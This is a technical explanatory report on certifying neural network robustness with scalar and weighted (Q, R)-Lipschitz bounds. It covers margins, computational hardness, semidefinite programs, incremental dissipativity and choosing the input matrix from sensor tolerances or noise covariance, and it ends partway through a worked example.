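# Weighted Lipschitz bounds for certifying neural network robustness

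## Lipschitz constants and robustness certificates

Certifying a neural network's robustness means proving that small changes to its input cannot change its output much. The simplest tool for this is the Lipschitz constant, a single number that limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. A weighted Lipschitz bound replaces that number with two matrices, so that some directions of change count for more than others.

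Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier f takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the input, chosen to change the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field's first decade, traces the idea to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem for δ. Szegedy and colleagues independently found that deep image classifiers can be fooled by altered images that look identical to the originals. Such perturbations take little computation to find, but random noise rarely produces one unless the noise is large, so a network can pass many tests with noisy inputs and still fail against a deliberate attack.

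Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed examples, makes attacks harder but guarantees nothing, because its search for the worst perturbation is only approximate. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. Its guarantee holds with high probability but requires many evaluations of the network. A known Lipschitz constant gives a deterministic guarantee from one evaluation. This guarantee, called a certificate, is a proof that the prediction stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set. It doesn't show that the prediction is correct, so an image that the network confidently misclassifies can still have a valid certificate.

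### The scalar constant and the margin

The scalar Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number ρ for which

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ ρ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b.

Both norms are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. For a linear map x ↦ Wx + b, ρ is the spectral norm of W (its largest singular value), which is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. For a differentiable network, ρ is the supremum, over all inputs, of the spectral norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives).

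To turn ρ into a certificate, let c be the predicted class at x. The margin m is the score of class c minus the highest score among the other classes. Take any rival class j. When the input moves from x to x + δ, the lead of c over j changes by

(e_c − e_j)ᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x)),

where e_c is the vector with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the size of this change is at most ‖e_c − e_j‖ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖. The first factor is √2 and the second is at most ρ‖δ‖. The lead was at least m to begin with, so it is still at least m − √2·ρ·‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change within distance ε as long as

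m > √2·ρ·ε.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the same result for any ℓp norm, with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2. The factor is 1 for p = 1 and 2 for p = ∞.

Suppose a network with ρ = 2 gives three classes the scores 5, 2 and 1. The margin is 3, and the certified radius is 3/(2√2), or about 1.06. A perturbation of that length can move the score vector by up to about 2.12. The most damaging change of that size lowers the top score by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5, so both equal 3.5. If the best proven upper bound on ρ for the same network is 20, the certified radius falls to 0.106, although the network is no less robust.

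A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of two classifiers around one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For an ordinary ResNet-56, the margin starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(0.07·√2), or roughly 100. A network built to have ρ ≤ 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

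### Computing the constant

Finding ρ exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. This is true even for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. A ReLU neuron passes on its input when the input is positive and returns zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off neurons stays fixed, the network is a linear map with a fixed spectral norm. The constant ρ is the largest of these norms over all the patterns that occur, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved NP-hardness by choosing the weights so that the squared norm for an on/off pattern s equals sᵀHs for a given matrix H. Maximising such an expression over a cube is a known NP-hard problem, so a fast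 method for Lipschitz constants would solve that problem too.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed this for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) for a network with d inputs, for any constant c > 0. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness of the exact problem for two layers to every ℓp norm, and notes that with three layers, approximation within any factor is NP-hard. According to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026), restricting the network to convex functions does not remove the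 difficulty.

These are worst-case statements, and small networks are often manageable. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computes exact Lipschitz constants for networks made of piecewise linear parts by splitting the input space into regions and discarding those that cannot contain the maximum. The running time is exponential in the worst case, but a user can stop the algorithm at any point and still have valid upper and lower bounds.

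For certification an upper bound is enough, since overestimating ρ only shrinks the radius. The cheapest one follows from composition. If the first layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the second by at most 4, the two together stretch them by at most 12. ReLU and tanh never stretch distances, so for a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_K

ρ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

where each factor is a spectral norm. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ, estimates each one quickly.

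The trouble is that the product is often far too large. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, give a tiny example with one input, two tanh neurons and one output:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5.

Each of its two weight matrices has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. But the slope of f is the slope of tanh at x + 1 minus the slope of tanh at 1 − x. Both slopes lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 in absolute value. The product bound doesn't account for this cancellation because it uses only the norm of each layer separately.

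In deeper networks the same loss recurs at every layer. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is aligned, after the activation, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. An activation can shrink individual coordinates, but it can do little to turn one direction into another. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random. In that case the product overestimates the true constant by a factor of about π per activation layer, or nearly 100 for five weight layers. They also trained small networks on a function of two variables, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. SeqLip, in the table below, is their bound, which corrects for misalignment between neighbouring layers.

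| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For the ten-layer network, the product is more than 1,100 times the grid-search value. A classifier with those figures and a margin of 3 would have a radius of about 0.12 using the grid-search value and about 0.0001 using the product. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, SeqLip lowered the bound from 36 million to about 5 million, which is still far too large.

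### Global and local constants

The constant ρ defined above is global because it covers every pair of inputs. A local constant covers only pairs within a chosen region and can be much smaller. For example, tanh has a global constant of 1, but its slope never exceeds 0.01 for inputs above 3.

A global constant needs to be computed only once, and each certificate then takes one evaluation of the network. A local constant gives larger radii, but it must be recomputed for each input, and the certificate holds only for perturbations inside the region the constant covers. Luo and colleagues contrast two methods for estimating local constants. Fast-Lip derives a true upper bound from the neurons that can switch on or off near the input, while CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients. CLEVER's estimates are often close, but they can't certify robustness because the steepest point may lie between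 the samples.

Some networks have only local Lipschitz constants. Dot-product attention, the central operation in the transformers used in today's language models, has no finite global constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input.

### Scalar certification in 2026

Most current work avoids the loose product by building the network so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then training it for large margins. Results are usually measured by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to billions of parameters and leads on nearly every measure it reports for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The one exception is CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 (about 0.42 when pixel values run from 0 to 1), where an older method, AOL, does better, with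 49.0% certified accuracy and 71.6% ordinary accuracy. The guarantees still come with a large loss of accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, an earlier method called BRONet reaches 12.1% certified accuracy at the same radius.

Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

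They also warn that software errors can invalidate a certificate even when the underlying theorem is sound. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates ρ and inflates the certified radius. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in one published certifier that let it report 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits as robust at radius 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

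### Ellipsoids, matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

Weighted bounds need a measure of length that depends on direction. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero vector v, and positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every v. A positive definite M defines the weighted norm ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv). When M is the identity matrix, this norm is ordinary Euclidean length.

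In two dimensions, the matrix M with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) gives vᵀMv = 2.5v₁² + 3v₁v₂ + 2.5v₂². The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean length, √2, but their weighted lengths ‖v‖_M are √8 ≈ 2.83 and √2 ≈ 1.41, so a step along (1, 1) counts twice as much as an equal step along (1, −1). The vectors with ‖v‖_M ≤ 1 fill an ellipse, tilted at 45 degrees, that reaches 0.5 from the centre along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). In general, the axes of the ellipsoid point along the eigenvectors of M, and an eigenvalue λ gives a half-length of 1/√λ. When a matrix R defines the weighted length of perturbations, the perturbation ellipsoid is the set of all δ with δᵀRδ ≤ ε². The Euclidean ball is the special case R = I.

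An activation function is called slope-restricted here if its slope between any two points lies in [0, 1]. ReLU and tanh meet this condition, but GELU, which is common in transformers, does not because its slope reaches about 1.13. If the input to a slope-restricted neuron changes by Δu and its output by Δy, then Δy(Δu − Δy) ≥ 0. Proofs about networks can use this inequality in place of the activation's exact shape, and because it is quadratic, it is easy to write with matrices.

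A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a matrix to be positive semidefinite, where each entry is a linear function of some unknowns plus a constant. For instance, the matrix with rows (t, 3) and (3, 1) is positive semidefinite exactly when t ≥ 9. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. Minimising t in this example gives 9, the square of the Lipschitz constant of the map x ↦ 3x. SDPs are convex, so every local minimum is global. Combined with the slope inequality, SDPs give much tighter bounds on ρ than the product of spectral norms.

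### What one number leaves out

Even the exact value of ρ has two limitations.

One limitation of a scalar Lipschitz constant is that it treats every input direction as if it were as sensitive as the network's most sensitive one. The map (x₁, x₂) ↦ (10x₁, 0.1x₂) has ρ = 10, so the scalar bound overstates the effect of a change in x₂ by a factor of 100. This matters mainly because perturbations are rarely equal in every direction. A change in lighting alters many pixels together, and two sensors feeding the same network may have very different errors or even different units.

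The other limitation is that the Euclidean norm on the output weights changes in all coordinates equally, even when one output sets a car's steering angle and another its cabin temperature. Similarly, the √2 certificate for classifiers treats every rival class alike, although confusing two breeds of dog may be harmless and confusing a pedestrian with a shadow is dangerous. Pauli and colleagues address both limitations with the condition ‖f(a) − f(b)‖_Q ≤ ‖a − b‖_R for all inputs a and b, where R encodes the expected perturbations and Q the importance of each output.

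## The weighted condition and its two matrices

Pauli and colleagues call a network f that satisfies this weighted condition (Q, R)-Lipschitz. The user chooses both matrices, which must be positive definite. The input matrix R has one row and column per input coordinate, and the output matrix Q has one per output coordinate. With Δu = a − b and Δy = f(a) − f(b), the condition is ‖Δy‖_Q ≤ ‖Δu‖_R for every pair of inputs a and b. Squaring both sides gives ΔyᵀQΔy ≤ ΔuᵀRΔu. If a perturbation δ lies in the ellipsoid δᵀRδ ≤ ε², the resulting change in output Δy therefore lies in the ellipsoid ΔyᵀQΔy ≤ ε².

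With Q = I and R = ρ²I, the right-hand side becomes √(ρ²ΔuᵀΔu) = ρ‖Δu‖, which gives the scalar condition. Other choices can weight directions unequally. A small weight in R limits how much the network may respond to input changes in that direction, and a large weight in Q limits how much that output may change. Multiplying both matrices by the same positive number leaves the condition unchanged.

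For the earlier map (x₁, x₂) ↦ (10x₁, 0.1x₂) with Q = I, the diagonal matrix R with entries 100 and 0.01 satisfies the condition with equality for every pair of inputs. For a change of 1 in x₂, R gives the exact output change, 0.1, whereas the scalar constant gives a bound of 10.

Notation varies. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026), a design for networks that process sequences, uses Q_in for R and Q_out for Q, and puts the input matrix first.

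### A change of units and axes

Every positive definite matrix M factors as LᵀL with L invertible, so ‖v‖_M is just the Euclidean length of Lv. Write Q = L_QᵀL_Q and R = L_RᵀL_R, and define a new function

g(u) = L_Q f(L_R⁻¹u).

Take any two inputs a and b of f, and let u = L_R a and v = L_R b. Then

‖g(u) − g(v)‖ = ‖L_Q(f(a) − f(b))‖ = ‖f(a) − f(b)‖_Q,

and ‖u − v‖ = ‖L_R(a − b)‖ = ‖a − b‖_R. Because L_R is invertible, every pair (u, v) comes from exactly one pair (a, b). So f is (Q, R)-Lipschitz exactly when g is 1-Lipschitz in the ordinary Euclidean sense.

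The generalisation is thus a change of units and axes at each end of the network. Replacing the first weight matrix W₁ with W₁L_R⁻¹ and the last one W_K with L_QW_K gives g (the last bias changes too, but it cancels in differences). Any method that bounds a scalar Lipschitz constant can then run on g, and if it proves a bound of c, then f is (Q, c²R)-Lipschitz. Conversely, any 1-Lipschitz network g yields a (Q, R)-Lipschitz network L_Q⁻¹g(L_R x). Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use the same method for signals that vary over time, with linear filters in place of the matrices, so that a model can be sensitive in only a selected range of frequencies.

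The equivalence also shows that the scalar constant depends on the choice of units. If a network takes a distance in metres and a temperature in degrees, switching the distance to millimetres can change the constant even though the network's behaviour stays the same. Specifying R makes the choice of units explicit.

### The Jacobian form

The definition compares pairs of inputs that may lie far apart. An equivalent version looks at one input at a time. Wherever f has a Jacobian J, it requires

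JᵀQJ ⪯ R.

Here A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite, that is, vᵀAv ≤ vᵀBv for every vector v. This relation is called the Loewner order. It is only a partial order, because A may be larger in one direction and B in another.

The Jacobian form comes from applying the condition to the inputs x and x + tv for a small number t. Dividing the squared condition by t² and letting t go to zero gives ‖Jv‖²_Q ≤ ‖v‖²_R for every v. For the converse, the total change in f from b to a is the integral of J(a − b) along the straight line between them. The weighted norm of this integral is at most the integral of the weighted norms, each of which is at most ‖a − b‖_R.

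ReLU networks need a separate argument because they have no Jacobian where a neuron switches on or off, and the line could run along such a boundary. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* proves that, for any norms on the input and output, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's norm. Where the Jacobian doesn't exist, the supremum uses limits of nearby Jacobians and averages of those limits instead. These can't exceed a bound that all the nearby Jacobians satisfy, so checking the points where J exists is enough.

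Software can still compute the wrong slope at a kink. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and therefore returns 2 at x = 0. Such errors require a coincidence among the weights that almost no network has.

For a ReLU network, the Jacobian form of the weighted condition is a finite list of matrix inequalities, one for each on/off pattern that occurs. The weighted condition is therefore no easier to check exactly than the scalar one.

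### Why there is usually no smallest R

Fix Q and ask which R gives the tightest bound. For a linear map x ↦ Wx the answer is simple. The Jacobian is W everywhere, so R = WᵀQW satisfies the condition with nothing to spare, and every other valid R lies above it in the Loewner order. (If W sends some direction to zero, this matrix is only semidefinite, and adding a tiny multiple of I makes it definite.)

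For a nonlinear map, R − JᵀQJ must be positive semidefinite at every input. The matrices R that satisfy this condition at a single input form a convex set, and the valid R are the intersection of these sets, which is also convex. This convexity makes it possible to search for R by semidefinite programming.

But the set of upper bounds usually has no smallest member. Kadison proved that two symmetric matrices have a least upper bound in the Loewner order only if one of them already lies above the other. Gaubert and Stott (2017) explain in *Tropical Kraus maps for optimal control of switched systems* that otherwise the two matrices have a continuum of minimal upper bounds, which are upper bounds with no other upper bound below them.

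The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) is a convenient example, since a small ReLU network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its Jacobian is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger. With Q = 1, the two matrices JᵀQJ are

- the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and
- the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

*An algorithm to exactly compute minimal upper bounds in the Loewner order* (Humeniuk, Jarry-Bolduc and colleagues, 2026) uses this same pair and shows that the identity and the matrix with rows (2, √2) and (√2, 2) are both minimal upper bounds. More generally, for every t ≥ 1, the matrix with t on the diagonal and ±√(t(t − 1)) off the diagonal is a minimal upper bound. The table gives the resulting bounds on the change in f for three input steps.

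| Rows of R | Step (1, 0) | Step (1, 1) | Step (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (4/3, 2/3), (2/3, 4/3) | 1.15 | 2 | 1.15 |
| (2, √2), (√2, 2) | 1.41 | 2.61 | 1.08 |
| Largest actual change | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving down the first three rows tightens the bound for steps that push the inputs apart and loosens it for the other two.

The first Jacobian limits the change in f to 1 for every step in the vertical strip |δ₁| ≤ 1, and the second does the same for the horizontal strip |δ₂| ≤ 1. A matrix R is valid exactly when its unit ellipse fits inside the square where the strips overlap. The unit circle touches all four sides of this square, as do infinitely many ellipses stretched along a diagonal, and none of them contains another.

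Humeniuk and colleagues also show how to reduce any valid bound to a minimal one. Their method repeatedly subtracts the largest possible multiple of a matrix eeᵀ, where e is a vector, and finishes within n steps for n × n matrices. The minimal bound it reaches depends on the vectors used. In the example, starting from 2I and subtracting along the two axes in turn gives I, while one subtraction along (1, −1) gives the matrix in the table's second row. The method takes a finite list of matrices as input, so it does not directly help with a network that has too many activation patterns to enumerate.

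A natural way to choose one R is to minimise trace(CR) for some positive definite matrix C. Gaubert and Stott prove that, for a finite set of matrices, each such C selects exactly one minimal upper bound, and every minimal upper bound is selected by some C. If perturbations δ are random and C is the average of δδᵀ, then trace(CR) is the average of ‖δ‖²_R. Choosing a minimal matrix therefore amounts to choosing which perturbations should get the tightest bounds. In the example, C = I selects R = I. If the perturbations of the two inputs instead have mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of about −0.94, the criterion selects the matrix with rows (2, √2) and (√2, 2).

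### The Lipschitz matrix

The input half of the weighted condition predates *LipKernel* by five years. Hokanson and Constantine (2019), in *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science*, wanted to reduce the number of runs that expensive engineering simulations require. For a function with one output they define a Lipschitz matrix L by

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ ‖L(a − b)‖.

In this report's notation, Q = 1 and R = LᵀL. The Jacobian form becomes ggᵀ ⪯ R, where g is the gradient of f.

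They choose R by minimising its trace, which equals the sum of the squared entries of L. Given sampled function values and gradients, they solve the SDP

minimise trace(R) subject to (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))² ≤ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀR(xᵢ − xⱼ) and gₖgₖᵀ ⪯ R,

for all sampled points and gradients. The same problem written in terms of L would not be convex.

A small determinant of R means a large ellipsoid, so minimising the determinant is an obvious alternative. Hokanson and Constantine reject it because the problem is not convex and because function values at finitely many points almost always allow a useless solution with determinant zero. For almost any direction, those values are consistent with a matrix under which f varies only along that direction. Gradient samples rule out such solutions when the gradients point in enough different directions.

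Their two-dimensional example also illustrates the rescaling equivalence. Suppose f is defined on the square [−1, 1]² and we want to know its value everywhere to within 0.5. This takes 9 evaluations with a scalar Lipschitz constant of 1, but only 3 with the Lipschitz matrix L whose rows are (1/4, 0) and (−1/4, 1). The 3 points are the centres of ellipses that cover the square. Equivalently, applying L to the square turns these ellipses into circles that cover the transformed square.

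The gain can be much larger in higher dimensions. On a circuit model with six inputs, warping the input region by L gives a volume about 110,000 times smaller than scaling it by the scalar constant, and the number of evaluations needed for high accuracy falls roughly in proportion. But a minimal R need not give a tighter bound than ρ²I in every direction. In this example, the largest singular value of L is 0.58, slightly above the estimated scalar constant of 0.54, while the smallest is 0.0014. The trace criterion allows a slightly looser bound in the most sensitive direction when the bounds in other directions are much tighter.

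Like CLEVER's sampled estimates, these matrices are not certificates. A finite sample imposes only some of the constraints, so the resulting R can be too small. Adding random samples corrects this only slowly when the steepest points are in the corners of the input region.

### Incremental dissipativity

Pauli and colleagues arrived at the two-matrix condition through control theory. In 1972 Willems introduced dissipativity, which describes a system by a stored quantity, such as energy, and a supply rate that depends on the system's input and output. The stored quantity cannot grow by more than the accumulated supply. Incremental dissipativity applies the same rule to the difference between two runs of the system.

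*On the incremental form of dissipativity* (Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni, 2022) traces the interest in differences between arbitrary runs to Zames's 1960 dissertation. Control theorists in the 1980s and 1990s mostly studied deviations from a single equilibrium, and differences between runs regained wide attention only after work by Lohmiller and Slotine in 1998.

A feedforward network has no memory and therefore no store, so the rule only requires the supply to be nonnegative for every pair of inputs. With the supply ΔuᵀRΔu − ΔyᵀQΔy, this is exactly the (Q, R)-Lipschitz condition. The Jacobian form also has a counterpart, since Sepulchre and colleagues note that, for smooth systems, incremental dissipativity is equivalent to the same inequality for infinitesimal differences. *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses this approach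 to analyse systems with memory.

The incremental property is harder to obtain for systems with memory. For example, the standard model of a capacitor satisfies the incremental version of passivity (roughly, never generating energy) only if the capacitor is linear.

Control theory's main contribution to neural networks is a way to chain layers. Here, a layer is called incrementally dissipative if the difference between two outputs, measured by one matrix, never exceeds the difference between their inputs, measured by another. If the first layer satisfies ‖Δh‖_X ≤ ‖Δu‖_R and the second satisfies ‖Δy‖_Q ≤ ‖Δh‖_X, then ‖Δy‖_Q ≤ ‖Δu‖_R. Any X that satisfies both inequalities works, and a good choice can capture cancellations that a product of norms misses.

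The earlier example f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5, with its product bound of 2, shows how. Let X be the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, so that ‖Δh‖_X = |Δh₁ + Δh₂| measures only the change in the sum of the two neurons. Because the two neurons move in opposite directions, ‖Δh‖_X ≤ |Δx|. The output is that sum minus a constant, so |Δy| = ‖Δh‖_X, and the chain proves a bound of 1. (This X is only semidefinite, but definite matrices get arbitrarily close to the same bound.)

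### What the cross term adds

That argument relied on tanh never decreasing. If the slopes could lie anywhere in [−1, 1], the two changes could add up and the bound of 2 would be correct. No weighted bound can express that tanh never decreases, because f and −f satisfy the same (Q, R)-Lipschitz conditions. A condition that distinguishes them needs a term that multiplies input changes by output changes.

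Revay and colleagues include such a term. Their recurrent equilibrium networks are models with memory in which the neurons' outputs jointly solve an equation at each time step. For a network without memory, their constraint becomes

−ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔuᵀSΔy + ΔuᵀRΔu ≥ 0.

(They give Q the opposite sign.) The matrix S need not be square, Q may be zero, and R no longer has to be positive definite. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) applies constraints of this type to individual layers. Several familiar properties are special cases:

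| Property | Q | S | R | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Q, R)-Lipschitz | Q | 0 | R | ΔyᵀQΔy ≤ ΔuᵀRΔu |
| Slope in [0, 1] (one neuron) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | Δy(Δu − Δy) ≥ 0 |
| Monotone | 0 | I | 0 | ΔuᵀΔy ≥ 0 |
| Strongly monotone, ν > 0 | 0 | I | −2νI | ΔuᵀΔy ≥ ν‖Δu‖² |
| Strictly output passive, κ > 0 | 2κI | I | 0 | ΔuᵀΔy ≥ κ‖Δy‖² |

When Q is positive definite, completing the square shows what S does. The constraint is equivalent to

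‖Δy − KΔu‖²_Q ≤ Δuᵀ(R + SQ⁻¹Sᵀ)Δu, where K = Q⁻¹Sᵀ.

Without S, the output change must lie in an ellipsoid centred on zero. Adding S moves the centre to KΔu, so the constraint keeps f close to the linear map K. For a single neuron with slope in [0, 1], the centre is a slope of 1/2 and the radius is 1/2.

A shift of this kind also turns a Lipschitz bound into monotonicity. Pauli and colleagues note that μu + h(u) is monotone whenever the network h has a Lipschitz constant below μ, because any change in u changes h(u) by less than it changes μu. Sepulchre and colleagues describe another link, the scattering transform from circuit theory. Since ‖Δu + Δy‖² − ‖Δu − Δy‖² = 4ΔuᵀΔy, a function from u to y is monotone exactly when Δu − Δy is never longer than Δu + Δy.

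The cross term matters most when a network's output feeds back into its input. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) consider a system whose state x becomes Ax + Bf(x) at each step, where the neural network f is the controller. Suppose the state is a single number and A = B = 1. The controller f(x) = −0.5x halves the state at every step, while f(x) = 0.5x increases it by half. Both controllers have a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. The stability condition that Hashemi and colleagues certify contains the product of the change in state and the change in controller output, so it can hold for the first controller and fail for the second.

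## Choosing the input matrix from expected perturbations

The natural way to choose R is to base it on the perturbations expected in the network's input. Pauli and colleagues describe this as rescaling the set of expected perturbations to the unit ball.

A direction with large expected variation needs a small weight, because the ellipsoid δᵀRδ ≤ ε² extends furthest in the directions with the smallest weights. A small weight also constrains the network more strictly, since it allows only a small response to changes in that direction. A very large weight means the user expects the input to hardly change, and it leaves the network almost free to respond when it does. It is easy to get this backwards and give an input a weight near zero because it "doesn't matter", which actually requires the network to ignore it.

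The expected perturbations determine R only up to a scale factor. If the output may change by at most t for any δ with δᵀPδ ≤ 1, then R = t²P. The examples below omit the factor t².

### Sensor tolerances

Suppose a controller reads a temperature accurate to ±2 K and a pressure accurate to ±500 Pa. A diagonal R with entries 1/2² = 0.25 and 1/500² = 0.000004, and ε = 1, describes an ellipse that reaches 2 K along one axis and 500 Pa along the other. With a single output and Q = 1, the network's output may change by at most 0.5 per kelvin and 0.002 per pascal.

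No Euclidean ball in these units matches the range of the sensors' errors. A radius of 2 covers pressure errors only up to 2 Pa, while a radius of 500 includes temperature errors up to 500 K.

Many practitioners already use a diagonal R implicitly, because they standardise their inputs. Standardisation divides each input by its standard deviation σᵢ over the training data, so a Euclidean ball around a standardised input is an ellipsoid with weights 1/σᵢ² in the original units. These weights reflect how much the data vary, which may have little to do with how large the measurement errors can be. For example, if the training temperatures have a standard deviation of 30 K and the pressures one of 1,000 Pa, tolerances of 2 K and 500 Pa become 0.067 and 0.5 in standardised units. A ball large enough to cover the pressure error then allows a temperature error of 15 K, which is 7.5 times the tolerance.

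### Noise with a known covariance

Often the available description of the perturbations is statistical. The covariance matrix Σ of a random perturbation has the variance of each input on its diagonal and the covariances between inputs off it. *Multivariate Lipschitz Analysis of the Stability of Neural Networks* (Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues, 2022) starts from zero-mean Gaussian noise. Its density is highest inside the ellipsoids δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ η, so R = Σ⁻¹ and ε = √η are natural choices.

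The probability that δ falls inside such an ellipsoid depends on η and on the number of inputs n, but not on Σ. A linear change of coordinates turns δ into n independent standard normal variables, and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the sum of their squares. This sum follows the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. For two inputs the probability is 1 − e^(−η/2), and setting it to 0.95 gives η = 5.99. The threshold grows with the number of inputs:

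| Inputs | η for 95% | ε = √η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 124 | 11.2 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 image) | 850 | 29.2 |

Each input adds 1 to the sum on average, so η is roughly n when n is large. This makes the certificate overly conservative for random noise in high dimensions. An ellipsoid that contains 95% of the noise on a 28 × 28 image also contains perturbations of 29 standard deviations in any single direction, which the noise will essentially never produce. For a linear function with one output, 95% of the noise changes the output by less than 1.96 of the output's standard deviations, but the largest change over the ellipsoid is 29.2 standard deviations, about 15 times as much. More generally, Gupta and colleagues derive that, for small perturbations, the largest output change over the ellipsoid is approximately √η times the output's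 largest standard deviation in any direction.

The thresholds also depend on the noise being Gaussian. If only the covariance is known, the mean of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is still n, and Markov's inequality guarantees 95% coverage with η = 20n. For two inputs, this raises η from 5.99 to 40.

### Correlated inputs

Two thermometers mounted side by side will share much of their error. Suppose each error has a standard deviation of 1 K and their correlation is 0.8. Then Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and

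R = Σ⁻¹ has rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78).

The positive correlation makes the off-diagonal entries negative, which reduces the weighted length of a step that moves both readings in the same direction. The 95% ellipse extends 3.28 K along (1, 1) and 1.09 K along (1, −1).

A user who ignores the correlation would take R = I and get a circle of radius 2.45 K. This circle is too large in one direction and too small in the other. The table illustrates this with two simple functions of the readings, listing the largest output change over each set.

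| Function | Circle (R = I) | Ellipse (R = Σ⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two readings | 1.73 | 2.32 |
| Difference of the two readings | 3.46 | 1.55 |

So dropping the off-diagonal entries is not a cautious simplification. For the average, it understates the effect of the noise by a quarter.

The estimated Σ has no inverse if one feature never varies, if two features always move together, or if there are no more samples than features. A common remedy is to use (Σ + τI)⁻¹ for a small positive τ, which adds τ to the variance in every direction. Using a single R also means assuming that the noise is the same for every data point. Randomised smoothing with a separate ellipsoid for each data point avoids this restriction.

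### Groups of inputs and the Lipschitz star

R can also serve as a diagnostic. Gupta and colleagues vary it systematically to find out which inputs are responsible for a network's Lipschitz constant. They pick a group K of inputs and give each input in K weight 1 and every other input weight 1/s², where s lies between 0 and 1. They then look for the smallest θ such that

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ θ‖a − b‖_R for all inputs a and b.

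In the notation used here, f is then (I, θ²R)-Lipschitz. At s = 1, all weights are equal and θ is the ordinary Lipschitz constant. As s shrinks, the weights on inputs outside K grow relative to those on inputs in K, and in the limit θ is the Lipschitz constant of the network with all inputs outside K held fixed. θ is called a partial Lipschitz constant.

Holding all inputs but one fixed gives a partial Lipschitz constant for that input. The global constant lies between the largest partial constant and the sum of them all. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has partial constants 3 and 4 and a global constant of 5.

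The Lipschitz star is a radar chart of these numbers. Each input has a branch, and for each value of s a polygon joins the partial constants marked on the branches. The outermost polygon, for s = 1, is regular because every partial constant then equals the global constant. The polygons shrink as s falls and never cross. An input whose partial constant stays large even for small s is sensitive by itself.

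A synthetic test shows why the breakdown matters. Gupta and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to imitate

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ − x₂² + 100x₃

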